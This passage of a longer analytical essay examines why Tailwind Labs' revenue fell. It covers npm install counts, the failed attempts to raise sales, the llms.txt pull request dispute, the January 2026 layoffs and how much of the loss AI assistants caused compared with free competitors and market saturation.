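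*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) compares weekly downloads of Tailwind CSS with the number of Stack Overflow questions tagged with its name. Downloads rose steadily while questions fell, following the general pattern. Developers read documentation much more often than they post questions, so the two need not fall at the same rate, but an assistant reduces the need for both in the same way.

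*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used the same kind of comparison for Reddit communities and found no decline in requests for information in the first six months, with results that rule out a drop larger than 3.4%. Stack Overflow was probably more vulnerable because a programming question often has one short answer that the developer can test at once. A class name is an extreme case, since the developer pastes it in and sees immediately whether the title fits.

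### What the install counts measure

Installs of the framework rose sharply over the same years. Tailwind Weekly's *1 Billion Downloads* reported in December 2024 that Tailwind CSS had taken seven years to pass a billion downloads. At the rate Wathan gave in September 2026, another billion takes about nine weeks.

Most of the dated figures come from a counter on the website of Socket, a software-security company. Joost's *The Tailwind paradox* also gives a monthly figure for January 2026.

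| Date | Installs from NPM | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 4.5 million a week | Tailwind Weekly |
| Late December 2025 | 23.3 million a week | Socket |
| January 2026 | 75 million a month | Joost |
| Late April 2026 | 84.7 million a week | Socket |
| Early September 2026 | 91.5 million a week | Socket |
| 9 September 2026 | Over 110 million a week | Wathan |

Weekly downloads grew about fivefold in the three years before the layoffs, then more than tripled in four months. The last week of December is quiet for programmers, which slightly exaggerates the jump. But DevPick's *tailwindcss* charts monthly downloads up to April 2026 on a scale that runs to 305 million, about four times Joost's figure for January.

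npm's *numeric precision matters*, an explanation from 2014 by the company that ran the registry, helps to explain how the count can grow so much faster than the number of developers. The count goes up by one each time the registry successfully sends out a copy of the package. It includes copies sent to automated build servers, to mirrors (other servers that keep duplicates of the registry), and to robots that download every package for analysis. Developers who reinstall a package usually get it from their own computer's saved copy, which adds nothing. npm advised people to treat the numbers as a rough guide to popularity and not as a number of users.

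Build servers matter most here. When a developer changes a project, a server often tests the change on a fresh virtual machine, downloads every package the project needs, builds the website and then deletes the machine, so the next change requires downloading everything again. If a coding agent makes 20 changes a day and each triggers two such builds, the project adds 40 installs a day, even though it has only one owner, who may never open the documentation. Agents that work on their own temporary machines add more installs.

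Automated traffic can make up most of a package's downloads. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in spring 2026 when daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then immediately fell back. Amplifying, the research group that Ong and Vikati write for, attributes the spike to automated systems.

Other measures show that real use grew too, but more slowly. W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for CSS frameworks* (2026) counts live websites, so repeated builds don't affect its figures. Tailwind CSS's share rose from 0.5% in January 2023 to 1.5% in January 2026, when Bootstrap still had 75%. Old sites stay online for years, so a newer framework always looks small in such a count. The 51% share that BetaKit reported comes from a survey of developers, and people who answer a survey about CSS are keener on new tools than the average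 website owner.

The threefold rise in W3Techs' figures happens to match Wathan's estimate. In the podcast episode that Gooding quotes, he said that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when documentation traffic peaked, and that this traffic had fallen by about 40%. If both are right, the documentation was getting about a fifth as many visits for the same amount of use as at the peak.

New users once made up for some of this because they had to read about the framework. An agent can now choose Tailwind CSS, install it and write the code for someone who, as Koren and colleagues point out, may not know which packages the project contains. Tailwind Labs still had to maintain the framework for all these users. In June 2025 Wathan said the company had more than $1 million in salary obligations for people who fixed bugs in a free tool. He told The Panel that everything on earth was using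 Tailwind, and that this was in many ways "purely a burden" for the business.

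## 2024 to 2025: a slow decline and the attempts to reverse it

Tailwind Labs spent almost all of 2024 rewriting its free framework, the company's largest project of 2024 and 2025. It released the rewrite as version 4 in January 2025. Two months later, Wathan told Bragg that the team had not put much effort into the paid products during the rewrite. Revenue had been falling since early 2023.

Wathan had reason to expect that it would pay anyway. In spring 2024 he told Orenstein on The Tuple Podcast that sales rose whenever the company released open-source work, even if the paid products stayed the same. They also rose on days when he only tweeted speed tests of version 4. But the tweets may just have led people who were already thinking of buying to do so sooner, and version 4 did not return the company to growth.

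The project also ran late. Wathan had first aimed for the end of June 2024. The team had a usable prototype after a month, then needed eleven more to make it work in other people's projects. One bug appeared only in Astro, a tool for building websites. Astro runs two builds for each site, and the classes found in one were not available to the other, so half the classes were missing from the finished stylesheet.

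Updating the documentation took six people about two months of full-time work, because the team had to check every page. That equals about a year's work for one person, at a company of eight. The work was partly marketing, but fewer people were reading the documentation. Costs were also rising. By October 2024 the company had hired another engineer and another designer, according to the notes to Wathan and Orenstein's podcast.

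In the spring 2024 conversation, Wathan wondered whether to use the company's profits, while they lasted, to build his next business. *Refactoring UI* had paid for Tailwind UI in the same way. He also asked whether the company would run out of programmers who wanted its templates. Orenstein did not think so, and he doubted that anyone could compete with version 4.

### $15,000 less each month

Wathan told Bragg in March 2025 that revenue had started to shrink, but in the same interview he called it "quite stable and predictable". A few weeks later, on The Panel, he said he thought sales had more or less reached a "comfortable floor". He did not notice that they were still falling until he plotted the trend at the end of 2025 and found that revenue was dropping by about $15,000 a month, as he recalled on Startups for the Rest of Us.

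At $299 a licence, $15,000 is about 50 sales a month, or fewer than two a day. Sales already rose and fell with releases and tweets, so such a small difference was hard to see.

An invented example shows why the bank balance didn't reveal the decline either. A company takes in $600,000 in its best month and has monthly costs of $150,000. Its revenue then falls by $15,000 every month. After two years, monthly revenue is down to $240,000, but the company still makes a $90,000 profit that month. If the owners have left the profits in the business, its bank balance is higher than ever. Six months later revenue equals costs, and the month after that the company makes its first loss. An owner who checks only whether the company can pay its bills would see no problem for two and a half years.

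Wathan said on Pragmatic AI that the company could still pay everyone and that he did not spend his days acting as its finance chief. Each month felt to him like the low point. If he had compared each month with the same month a year earlier, a steady decline of $15,000 a month would have shown up as a drop of $180,000.

The belief that revenue would not fall below a certain level also made the company's new ideas look more useful than they were. An idea that brings in an extra $15,000 a month is a clear gain if revenue is stable, but it delays the problem by only one month if revenue is falling by that amount every month.

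### A job board, a component kit and a higher price

On The Panel, Wathan listed his last four big attempts to increase revenue, going back to mid-2023. The first was Tailwind Jobs, a board where employers could pay to advertise to developers who liked the framework. It would have earned money from the documentation's visitors without selling them anything. Tailwind Labs could hardly sell any advertisements and closed the board. Wathan told Bragg that people call themselves React or Rails developers, after the main tool they work with, but nobody's job title is "Tailwind developer".

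Catalyst, the kit of React components, was supposed to raise the conversion rate. Customers who did not buy the whole library nearly always chose the Application UI pack, but its examples were separate pieces with a lot of duplicated code. The company spent most of a year building Catalyst as a kit whose parts worked together, but revenue did not change.

Around September 2024, the company raised the price of all-access from $299 to $399. Wathan expected to lose some buyers but earn more from the rest. Instead, the number of buyers fell by about a quarter, which cancelled out the increase. Daily revenue stayed so level that he could not tell from the chart when the price had changed. After two weeks he went back to $299 because he preferred to have more customers for the same revenue. Casel rightly thought two weeks was a short test, but the result gave no sign that a higher price would help.

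Wathan had also considered bigger changes to the business. In December 2023, Hackers Incorporated's *Revisiting the Tailwind Labs business model* discussed opening a marketplace for templates or selling software by subscription. By 2025 he thought he would hate running a subscription software company. He would have to hire support staff and worry about outages and lost customer data, and he already made more money than he needed.

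### Tailwind Plus and the free course

In March 2025 Tailwind UI became Tailwind Plus and moved to the same web address as the documentation. Wathan assured customers in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that the price and content had not changed and that they would still pay only once. The new name left room for products other than components, such as colour palettes, code editor themes and a private community. He called the change "a big risk".

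Moving the paid pages to improve their search ranking was a sensible response to the discovery effect, but it came late. By 2025, a developer who wanted a navigation bar could ask an AI assistant to make one instead of searching for one.

On the same day, the company launched a free email course called *Build UIs That Don't Suck*. In each video, Wathan fixed a common flaw in a web page step by step, using examples from the paid library. He hoped that people who saw this much care would want the rest of the components. The third email recommended Tailwind Plus and offered a discount, and the fifth made a stronger pitch.

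More than 15,000 people signed up for the course in about three weeks. Wathan estimated that 13,000 of them were not yet customers, and only 25 of those bought anything, about one in 520. He had hoped for seven to ten extra sales a day, which at full price would have brought in $63,000 to $90,000 a month and made up for four to six months of decline. At the actual rate, the course brought in less than $11,000 a month, which made up for about three weeks of decline.

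Wathan concluded that the likely reason was that people found the course on the company's website, where they could already see Tailwind Plus, so he was pitching again to people who had probably ignored the first offer. An advertisement for *Refactoring UI* beside the documentation had doubled the book's sales, because the book had its own website and many of the documentation's readers had never seen it. The job board, Catalyst and the price rise had also depended on people who were already visiting the company's website.

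Justin Jackson, Casel's co-host, suggested emailing the people who had finished the course to ask why they hadn't bought. This would have been an easy way for Wathan to tell whether they were using ChatGPT instead or just weren't interested, since anyone who had taken the course already knew the product existed.

That spring, Wathan was most excited about making videos. He had learned from comments on the course that many people knew Tailwind CSS but not who made it. The company's YouTube channel had earned an award for reaching 100,000 subscribers, but it had posted nothing in the year before the course. He and Schoger were looking at a 3,000-square-foot warehouse to use as a studio. Videos could reach people who no longer opened the documentation, so they would address the discovery effect better than another offer on the website, but they would not address the replacement effect.

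### Customers with nothing left to buy

Wathan estimated that about 20,000 people had bought Tailwind UI, and he had nothing more to sell them. Some companies wrote in to cancel their subscriptions, and the team told them they didn't have one. To earn more from existing customers, Wathan planned a paid Tailwind course. He was working on it in June 2025, but that November's Black Friday offer did not include it.

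He also became less willing to give code away. The plain HTML components had never included the JavaScript that makes a menu open or a dialog box close. In the past he would have released that code as a free library, but on the June episode of The Panel he said that only licence holders would get it. He saw no reason to maintain difficult code for free that someone else could use to build a competing product. This gave the paid library something that free collections could not simply copy, though a developer could still ask an assistant to write a working menu.

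In July 2025 the company started what Tailwind Weekly called its first sponsorship programme. According to Tailwind CSS's *Become a Tailwind Insider*, an individual membership costs $120 a year and includes a private chat group with the team, early documentation, editor themes and the instructions Wathan gives his own AI coding assistants. In March he had listed several of these as ideas for Tailwind Plus, where buyers would have paid once. Offering them for a yearly fee gave people who already owned everything else a reason to pay again.

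The membership fee was too small to make up for the lost sales. A member pays the equivalent of $10 a month, so the company would have needed 1,500 new members every month to offset that month's fall in revenue. Companies could pay more through a separate Partner tier, which was promising because large firms' payments would not depend on how many people read the documentation. But before 2026 the company had trouble finding sponsors, and some of the firms it approached did not reply.

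Wathan had come to sponsorship reluctantly. He told Walling that he had taken "an irrational amount of pride" in supporting open-source work with a product people wanted, and had hated the thought of living on donations. In 2026 he still defended one-time licences for individuals, but thought that selling subscriptions to teams from the start could have made a substantial difference. Walling would have gone further and sold packages with support to mid-sized companies for $5,000 or $10,000 a year. He knew of a few component businesses that earned well this way, although AI was hurting them too.

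### Looking for a product that worked with AI

Wathan readily used AI himself. By June 2025 he had built an entire website template in Cursor without typing any of the code, and he liked the result. He and Schoger were also designing a video editor for their own use. But he had not found a way for Tailwind Labs to earn money from the AI tools that were taking its customers.

On 21 November, Wathan (2025) said on his podcast, *Adam's Morning Walk*, that revenue was "way down" and that his best ideas had not worked. Three days later he asked what the company should build with AI, and refused to believe that anyone wanted "yet another textarea-to-website generator".

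Wathan objected to the text box as an interface for designing pages. In a passage that Jackson replayed on his podcast, Wathan described designers who ask an AI for a page and then refine it request by request, which works because they can see what is wrong and know what to ask for. Wathan's customers wanted their pages to look good but were not designers, so he did not see how they could describe a good page or correct a poor one. Jackson agreed that the interface was the weak point. When he made animations with AI, changing one detail in a prompt often changed everything else, and he wanted a way to keep the parts he liked.

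They had found a weakness in the tools, but it mattered less for sales than Wathan hoped. Someone who can't tell a good pricing page from an average one may be satisfied with the average one, especially if it costs nothing extra.

The company's Black Friday sale that month included a modest product for people who used AI. Wathan had given up such sales by 2022, but Tailwind CSS's *Black Friday Deals* (2025) lists the personal licence at 269 Canadian dollars, down from 349, and the licence with *Refactoring UI* at 349, down from 549. At 23% off, the company needed 30% more buyers to earn the same revenue from personal licences. Anyone who bought early at the discount would also not be paying full price in January.

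Buyers also received AGENTS.md rules, which are instructions for coding agents, "straight from the creator of Tailwind". Tailwind Weekly had recommended the Insiders' version to anyone tired of assistants writing outdated Tailwind code. Most of the company's earlier ideas had tried to sell more to the remaining visitors, but these rules were useful because developers had switched to AI. Derrick Reimer, a software founder and customer quoted on the sale page, had found a similar use for Catalyst. He liked seeing how Tailwind's creators structured their components, so that he "or my AI agents" could copy their methods.

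But a short text file was easy to imitate, and the company offered it only as a bonus. A full product based on the same idea, ui.sh, did not come until 2026. On 2 December Wathan talked about building a design tool instead. A week later he recorded an episode about feeling slower and slower while everyone else moved fast.

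## November 2025 to January 2026: the llms.txt request, the forecast and the layoffs

While Wathan was recording those episodes, a pull request on GitHub had not been answered. A pull request is a set of finished changes that a project's maintainers can accept or close. This one, number 2388 for the Tailwind CSS documentation website, came from a developer with the username quantizor. It would publish the entire documentation as one plain-text file for AI coding assistants, at an address ending in "llms.txt".

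Gooding dates the request to 18 November 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 19 November, and time zones could explain the difference. Alpha Insights' *The AI Blind Spot* gives 6 January, which must be wrong, because by then people had been asking for weeks why nobody had reviewed it. On Pragmatic AI, Wathan remembered the request as six months old. It had been open for seven weeks when he closed it, though people had been asking him for a file like this since at least June.

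Sebin writes in *Tailwind* that quantizor contacted employees to ask for a review and got no response. Wathan said on Pragmatic AI that he ignored the request because he was already worried about traffic, and the file would make it easier for people not to visit the site.

### What an llms.txt file contains

A documentation page on the web includes menus, buttons and scripts that a language model doesn't need. An llms.txt file leaves them out. It uses Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. As specification.website describes the format, the file starts with the site's name and a short summary, which a few paragraphs of context may follow. After that come lists of links, each with a description. An invented one for Tailwind CSS might begin like this:

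```markdown
# Tailwind CSS
> A framework for styling web pages with utility classes.

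## Docs
- [Padding](/docs/padding.md): Space inside an element.
- [Theme variables](/docs/theme.md): Your own colours, fonts and sizes.
```

Each link leads to a Markdown copy of one documentation page. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add their company's shade of green to a project that uses version 4. The agent fetches the short list, follows the second link, finds that custom colours now belong in the project's CSS, and puts the green there. Without the list, it might write the outdated JavaScript settings file instead. Either way, the developer sees only the finished change.

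quantizor's file would have worked a little differently. According to the description that Walker reproduces, it was a text-only copy of all the documentation pages, one after another, instead of a list of links. Some projects publish both kinds. When udhaykumarbala (2026), in *feat*, added them to the documentation of a project called 0G, the list took up 12 kilobytes and the complete text 484. Language models process text in tokens, which average about four characters of English, so the list comes to around 3,000 tokens and the complete text to around 120,000. With the complete text, an agent cannot pick the wrong page, but nearly everything it reads has nothing to do with the task.

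### Whether AI systems read these files

AI coding assistants can read an llms.txt file when somebody points them to it. Mantine, a free library of interface components, has instructions for this. In the editor Cursor, developers type "@Docs" and give the file's address. In Windsurf, a similar editor, they can save the address in a rules file so they don't have to repeat it. With ChatGPT or Claude, they mention it in the conversation.

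There is much less evidence that AI systems look for these files on their own. The first version of the convention relied on agents guessing that a site had one at its top-level address, an approach specification.website calls "the part that never worked". In the forum thread *Discourse is Agent Ready*, a commenter who works in AI and search optimisation wrote that nobody had proved the files made a difference, and that Google had said it did not use them. This is one person's account, and it is weak evidence about coding agents, which work differently from a search engine.

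Website owners have adopted the files anyway. Discourse's *Automatically generated llms.txt* announces a default file for every site that runs on its forum software. Most of the text tells agents how to behave, for example to fetch only the pages they need and to post only when a person asks them to.

For Tailwind Labs, then, the file would mainly have affected developers who chose to connect it to their tools. Many of them probably used the documentation heavily, or they would not have bothered. Some had asked for Markdown copies of single pages to paste into a chatbot. They would still have had to open the website to copy the text, whereas with an llms.txt file an agent could fetch it on its own.

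### Six months until costs exceeded revenue

Over the Christmas break, Wathan made the forecast that showed revenue falling by about $15,000 a month. He said on Pragmatic AI that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months if the decline continued.

If a decline of $15,000 a month would use up the company's surplus in six months, the surplus was about $90,000 a month. This figure is inferred from those two numbers, and Wathan did not give it himself. On Startups for the Rest of Us he put the deadline at "six or seven months", and seven months would mean a surplus of about $105,000 a month.

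Counting from January, a monthly surplus of $90,000 would shrink to $75,000 in February and $15,000 in June, and reach zero in July. Wathan called his podcast episode about the forecast "We had six months left", and Gooding wrote of six months of "runway", which usually means the time until a company's money runs out. But the money would have lasted longer if the owners had left all of the surplus in the business. The company would have made a total of $315,000 from January to June, enough to cover its losses from August until the end of January 2027.

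But Wathan and his partners had taken profits out over the years, and he told Walling that it made no sense to put personal money into a business that wasn't working. He also ruled out loans. The company would therefore be unable to afford its staff once monthly costs overtook revenue.

### Why he cut in January

Wathan laid off three of the company's four engineers on 6 January 2026. The company was still profitable, and a new product might have reversed the decline. But he had been trying to reverse it for two years, and he told Walling that he could not control the result however hard he worked. He thought it would be irresponsible not to plan for the worst case.

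His worst case was having to tell people one day that their jobs were gone and that the company had no money for severance pay. "I wouldn't be able to live with myself doing that," he said. By laying people off early, he could give them all what he called "a really healthy severance".

According to PPC Land, Tailwind Labs advertised engineering jobs in 2024 at $250,000 to $300,000 a year in total pay. Assuming the three engineers earned that much and each received three months' severance, the total cost would have been about $190,000 to $225,000. That is close to the whole surplus the company could expect from January to March, and in July it would have had no surplus to pay severance from.

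At the same salaries, laying off three engineers would save $62,500 to $75,000 a month, enough to offset only four or five months of decline. The company would have stopped making a profit in November or December instead of July. Wathan said on Pragmatic AI that the company should be in a good place as long as some of its new work began "to turn things around a little bit". Without new revenue, he would have faced the same decision again within the year, with one engineer left.

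In kevlened's *Creators of Tailwind laid off 75% of their engineering team*, a discussion on Hacker News, the owner of a small business was sad that Tailwind Labs had laid people off before trying to charge a recurring fee for updates. The owner had made the same switch about 20 years earlier and expected a disaster, but got only one angry call, from a customer who then stayed. Recurring fees had since brought in about 70% of the business's lifetime revenue.

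Tailwind Labs would have found the switch harder. All-access customers had already paid for every future update, so the company could not charge them again without breaking its promise. It could have charged new customers every year, but it was running short of them. It could also have built a new subscription product, but that would have taken time, and Wathan would have been risking the money for the engineers' severance.

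The layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder. Adding the three engineers who were laid off gives the eight people Wathan often mentioned. The company lost three quarters of its engineers but three eighths of its people, a distinction that headlines about "75% layoffs" often obscured. Wathan said he used the percentage because "3 people" undersold the impact, according to PPC Land.

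### Two replies on GitHub

At about the same time, a commenter on the pull request asked when anyone was going to look at it. Wathan told Walling that the comment was "sort of rude" and got under his skin.

Wathan closed the request with his first reply, which Sebin reproduces. He wrote that he had more important things to do, such as working out how the business could make enough money. He argued that making the documentation easier for language models to read would mean fewer visits, so fewer people would learn about the paid products. He said the company might add the file one day, and did not mention the layoffs.

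After other users objected, Wathan wrote a second, longer reply, which Weichart copied with its date, 7 January. In it he disclosed that 75% of the engineering team had lost their jobs "yesterday because of the brutal impact AI has had on our business". Accounts differ on when he wrote the first reply. Gooding dates it to the day after the layoffs, and Wathan said the same on Pragmatic AI, but on Startups for the Rest of Us he recalled replying on the day of the layoffs.

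In the second reply, Wathan also published for the first time the two figures that made the story famous. He gave the 40% fall in traffic as part of his general explanation, and the 80% fall in revenue further down, in an answer to a user called mtsears4. He gave a starting date only for the traffic, perhaps because he was arguing with a critic rather than publishing accounts.

Wathan also did not say where the missing visitors had gone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* (2026) originally blamed Google in its headline, then replaced "Google" with "AI". The site suspected Google's AI-generated search answers and asked Wathan whether he meant those or the assistants built into coding tools. Both can answer a developer's question before the developer reaches the documentation, but only the coding assistants also write the web page's code.

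On the same day, Wathan released "We had six months left", a 33-minute episode of the podcast he recorded on walks with his dog. He said in a passage that Gooding quotes that the situation was "significantly worse than I realized". He felt like an idiot because he had built a framework that everyone used and still couldn't pay eight people to work on it. Towards the end, he spent several minutes recommending the three engineers to other employers, describing what each did best and offering references. He later told Walling that he had no strategy in releasing the episode and was "just venting".

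The pull request drew hundreds of comments. When users pushed back, Wathan briefly made the repository private. The Decoder reports that he later called this an overreaction and attributed it to the financial strain. According to PPC Land, the thread was locked to ordinary users on 8 January. By then the Hacker News discussion had 635 comments. Wathan thanked people for their support and wrote, "We'll figure it out I'm sure." Companies had already begun offering to sponsor the framework.

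### Would the file have cost sales?

Tailwind Labs would lose a sale because of the llms.txt file only if a developer connected the file to an assistant, opened fewer pages as a result, and so missed a product they would have bought. This surely would have happened to someone, but Wathan gave no estimate of how often. On Pragmatic AI he called lower traffic "the expected outcome in my mind", which was a reasonable guess, but he had no measurement to support it.

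The Decoder adds that the Markdown files did not mention the paid products. Tailwind Labs could have described Tailwind Plus in the paragraph of context that the llms.txt format allows, but an agent that fetches the file to check a colour setting has no reason to pass the advertisement on to the developer.

Many critics thought the fight was pointless because AI systems already knew Tailwind CSS. Gooding notes that language models could already read the documentation through web crawling, and calls the llms.txt file "largely symbolic". One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had seen Claude and another model, GLM, try several times to add Tailwind classes to a project that did not have Tailwind installed.

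The argument holds for the common classes but is weaker for anything recent. A member of the Discourse thread wrote that models knew the software "REALLY well", but as it had been two years earlier, and that even a recent model had not heard of one of its newer features. Tailwind CSS had the same problem with version 4.

If agents already knew everything in the documentation, the file would have done Tailwind Labs no harm, but it would not have helped users much either. But Wathan wrote that he could "totally see the value in the feature" and wanted to find a way to offer it without making the company's situation worse.

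Another objection was that refusing would not bring anyone back. Alpha Insights argues that agents were already using the documentation, and that a company that blocks them gets nothing in return. But Wathan had only declined to publish a more convenient copy, and agents could still fetch the ordinary web pages.

The rest of the objection is right. Withholding an llms.txt file had not protected documentation traffic, which had already fallen by 40%. At best, Wathan could hope to avoid speeding up the decline. He mainly replied that every second he spent on free features was a second he wasn't spending on turning the business around and making sure the remaining staff got paid.

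That was a fair reason not to start a new project in the week of the layoffs, but it doesn't explain the previous seven weeks of delay. quantizor had already written the code, and reviewing it would probably have taken hours or days, not months. Wathan gives a more convincing reason on Pragmatic AI, where he says he left the request alone because he was worried about traffic. He was frustrated that a change that would be good for users was bad for the company, which put him "against your customers".

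Some users objected to the priorities themselves. PPC Land reports that mtsears4 thought closing the request sent users the message that their money mattered more than helping them. quantizor maintained that the file would complement the documentation, not replace it. kevlened's *GitHub Pull Request Proposes LLM-Optimized Documentation Endpoint for Tailwind CSS* quotes a commenter who argued that anyone who wants to earn money from software should first make it as easy as possible to use.

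That last argument had been true of Tailwind Labs for years, but by 2026 more users no longer meant more revenue. Wathan wrote that if he could not fix that, Tailwind CSS would become "unmaintained abandonware" with nobody employed to work on it. He had the stronger argument, because an easier framework helped the company only if some of the extra users paid, and an llms.txt file gave them no new way to pay.

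Commenters suggested that Tailwind Labs charge for AI access to its documentation, either by selling access to an MCP server, a service that connects AI assistants to outside tools and information, or by charging a small fee each time an agent requested a page. But the documentation was public, so anyone could have made a text version and shared it for free, and developers were already sharing free sets of rules for version 4.

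The most personal accusation came from a user called PaulRBerg, who pointed out that Tailwind Labs already sold AGENTS.md rules for AI assistants through its sponsorship programme, and suggested that the company was holding back the free file to protect the paid one. Wathan replied that the rules were "just a short markdown file" of his own opinions about writing Tailwind code, and "not the docs at all". He resented the suggestion that he was hiding his intentions.

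An agent can learn from the documentation file which classes exist and what they do, and from the rules file which of those classes Wathan would choose. A developer could want both. Tailwind Labs had also advertised the rules openly, including on its Black Friday sale page, so the accusation of a hidden motive is wrong. But PaulRBerg was right that the company had found something to sell to people who used AI, and that better free material for agents might make the rules a little harder to sell.

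## How much of the revenue loss AI caused

The fall in traffic cannot by itself explain the fall in revenue. According to Willison's copy of Wathan's GitHub reply, traffic fell 40% and revenue fell close to 80%. With traffic at 60% of its peak and revenue at about 20%, the average visit in early 2026 brought in about a third of what it had in early 2023 (0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 0.33).

### Splitting the 80%

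The share of the revenue loss attributed to lost visits depends on whether they are subtracted before or after the drop in revenue per visit. If revenue starts at $100, losing 40% of visits leaves $60, and cutting revenue per visit to a third then leaves $20. Each step takes away $40, so lost visits account for half the loss. In the opposite order, the cut in revenue per visit takes away $67 and the lost visits only $13, or a sixth of the total.

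Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, and the order of an addition doesn't matter:

**ln(0.60) + ln(0.33) = ln(0.20)**, or **−0.51 − 1.10 = −1.61**

Lost visits account for 0.51 of the 1.61, or about 32% of the fall. Lower revenue per visit accounts for the other 68%. If revenue fell by only 70%, as Walling remembered, lost visits account for about 42%.

The 32% is not AI's share of the loss, because AI is not the only thing that can lower both numbers. For example, experienced developers look up fewer class names, and Tailwind Labs' own editor extension completes the names without AI.

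The split also assumes that the lost visits were as valuable as the remaining ones. If newcomers made 40% of the visits and 80% of the purchases, and then all stopped coming, traffic would fall by 40% and revenue by 80%, even though the remaining visitors were as willing to buy as before. The real case was surely less extreme, but newcomers were the most likely future customers, and basic questions had almost vanished from Stack Overflow. Lost visits therefore probably account for more than 32% of the revenue loss.

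Lost visits could account for even more of the fall in revenue if some of the remaining visits came from bots, which don't buy anything. In the Hacker News discussion of the layoffs, someone who had reviewed another company's analytics described a surge of visits from Singapore and Beijing, and attributed it to AI bots and crawlers. If bots made a sixth of the remaining visits to Tailwind's documentation and none in 2023, human traffic would have halved, and lost visits would account for 43% of the fall.

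The revenue peak was also unusually high. Wathan and Orenstein say the business had just doubled after the switch to all-access. Part of that growth probably came from upgrades that each customer could buy only once. Measured from the level before the doubling, revenue fell by about 60%.

Another commenter on Hacker News proposed using the conversion rate to test whether AI was to blame. The commenter argued that if traffic falls and the rate holds steady, language models are part of the cause, but if the rate rises, their effect is doubtful. The commenter did not consider a falling rate, which is what happened at Tailwind Labs. The rate would fall if AI replaced the paid components, but it would also fall if free components replaced them or if there were a shortage of new customers.

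### A market that already knew Tailwind

Tailwind Labs depended on developers who were new to the framework, but by the time sales peaked, most developers had already heard of it. The State of CSS survey collected 14,310 responses in October 2022 (Greif, 2022). According to Calou's *Do CSS framework users actually know CSS?*, only 4.1% of respondents had never heard of Tailwind, about 46% had used it, and another 25% knew of it but were not interested.

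The remaining quarter had not tried Tailwind but wanted to, so the company still had potential users. However, its fastest growth may have been over. WP Tavern's *State of CSS 2020 Survey Results* reports that Tailwind won the "Most Adopted Technology" award that year, with a 17.8% rise over 2019 in respondents who would use it again.

A hypothetical market of one million developers shows how slowing adoption affects sales. Each year, 30% of the developers who don't yet use a given framework start using it, and 1% of these new users buy a $300 licence.

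| Year | New users | Total users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 | $900,000 |
| 2 | 210,000 | 510,000 | $630,000 |
| 3 | 147,000 | 657,000 | $441,000 |
| 4 | 103,000 | 760,000 | $309,000 |
| 5 | 72,000 | 832,000 | $216,000 |

In this example, the number of users nearly triples from the first year to the fifth, while revenue falls by 76%. Those numbers are close to Tailwind's, even though the example has no AI in it. In reality, new programmers enter the market every year, so sales would level off above zero.

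Saturation is hard to reconcile with how fast Tailwind CSS kept growing. Wathan estimated that it was about three times as popular in 2026 as when documentation traffic peaked. If that means three times as many people used it, then twice as many new users arrived in the three years after the peak as in the framework's first five, and new customers should have been plentiful. Saturation can explain the loss only if most of the growth came from existing users who started more projects, or from automated systems. If the growth came from people whose AI assistant chose Tailwind for them, that would point to AI instead.

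### Licences that nobody renews

Because Tailwind Labs sold one-time licences, its revenue fell as soon as new customers became scarce, though the licences themselves drove nobody away. Joost, who bought all-access several times for different companies, calls the pricing a "ticking time bomb regardless of AI", because only a limited number of front-end developers will ever pay $299 for components. A Hacker News commenter compared the company to a local gym that sells lifetime memberships until it runs out of people to sign up.

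Visits from existing customers, who have nothing left to buy, also lower revenue per visit, but this effect must have been small. Even if all of the roughly 20,000 customers had opened the documentation 50 times a month, they would have made a million visits a month, about a tenth of the website's traffic in 2025. Team licences add more people, but far too few to explain a two-thirds fall in revenue per visit.

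### Free components arrived at the peak

A strong free competitor, shadcn/ui, appeared in January 2023, almost exactly when sales peaked. It gained 39,500 GitHub stars (bookmarks users give to projects they like) that year, 6,800 of them in January. It ranked first among all JavaScript projects in that year's JavaScript Rising Stars, a yearly ranking based on GitHub stars.

A Hacker News commenter who had used Tailwind UI extensively thought shadcn/ui had hurt sales much more than AI had. With shadcn/ui, developers type a short command such as "npx shadcn add button" to add a button's source code to their project. Once this was possible, the commenter lost the motivation to copy, paste and adapt Tailwind UI's components. They also pointed out that other paid component kits still earned substantial revenue. They dated shadcn/ui's release to September 2023, months after the peak, so the January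 date makes their case stronger.

shadcn/ui supplies parts such as buttons and menus more than finished marketing pages, so it competed most directly with the Application UI pack, the best-selling single pack. Catalyst, Tailwind Labs' own kit of such parts, came out eleven months after shadcn/ui and cost money.

Other free collections grew too. daisyUI (2025) reports 22 million downloads of its component library in 2025, up from 13 million in 2024. Automated systems inflate these counts, as they do Tailwind's, but paid components had more free competition than in 2020.

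The later growth of free components is hard to separate from AI. RedMonk's *UI Component Libraries shadcn/ui and the Revenge of Copypasta* (April 2025) called shadcn/ui a dominant force and predicted that AI-assisted programming would help it grow further. AdminLTE's *shadcn/ui vs MUI vs Ant Design* (2026) reports that shadcn/ui's downloads rose about tenfold in the year to March 2026. When a developer asks the AI product v0 for a page, it builds the page with free components, so Tailwind Labs may have lost that customer to both shadcn/ui and AI.

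Models can also make components without using anyone's library. State of CSS's *Other Tools* (2026) suggests that the biggest threat to Tailwind CSS may be developers using no framework at all. It cites how easily language models generate component libraries for a single project, as well as improvements in CSS itself.

### A weaker market for web developers

A weak job market may have reduced Tailwind Labs' sales, because freelancers with fewer clients would have had fewer reasons to buy a $149 pack. There is little evidence that this happened, and none that it had a large effect. Matt Stauffer, the host of Pragmatic AI, says that his web consultancy, Tighten, had a hard time in 2022, but Tailwind Labs' sales were rising that year. Go Make Things' *When the tech leopard eats your face*, a hostile blog post, says that CSS specialists now struggle to find work that covers rent and food. It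 gives no figures, and it partly blames Tailwind because companies let back-end programmers use it to do the styling. Many of Tailwind Labs' customers were also working on side projects, which don't depend on having clients.

### What the timing supports

Tailwind Labs' revenue peaked within a few months of ChatGPT's release. But shadcn/ui appeared in the same months, and the upgrades to all-access could not continue for long, so the date of the peak alone doesn't show which of these contributed to the decline.

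AI's capabilities at the time are more informative. Early chatbots could already save a developer a visit to the documentation, but in November 2023 v0 was still good only for first drafts.

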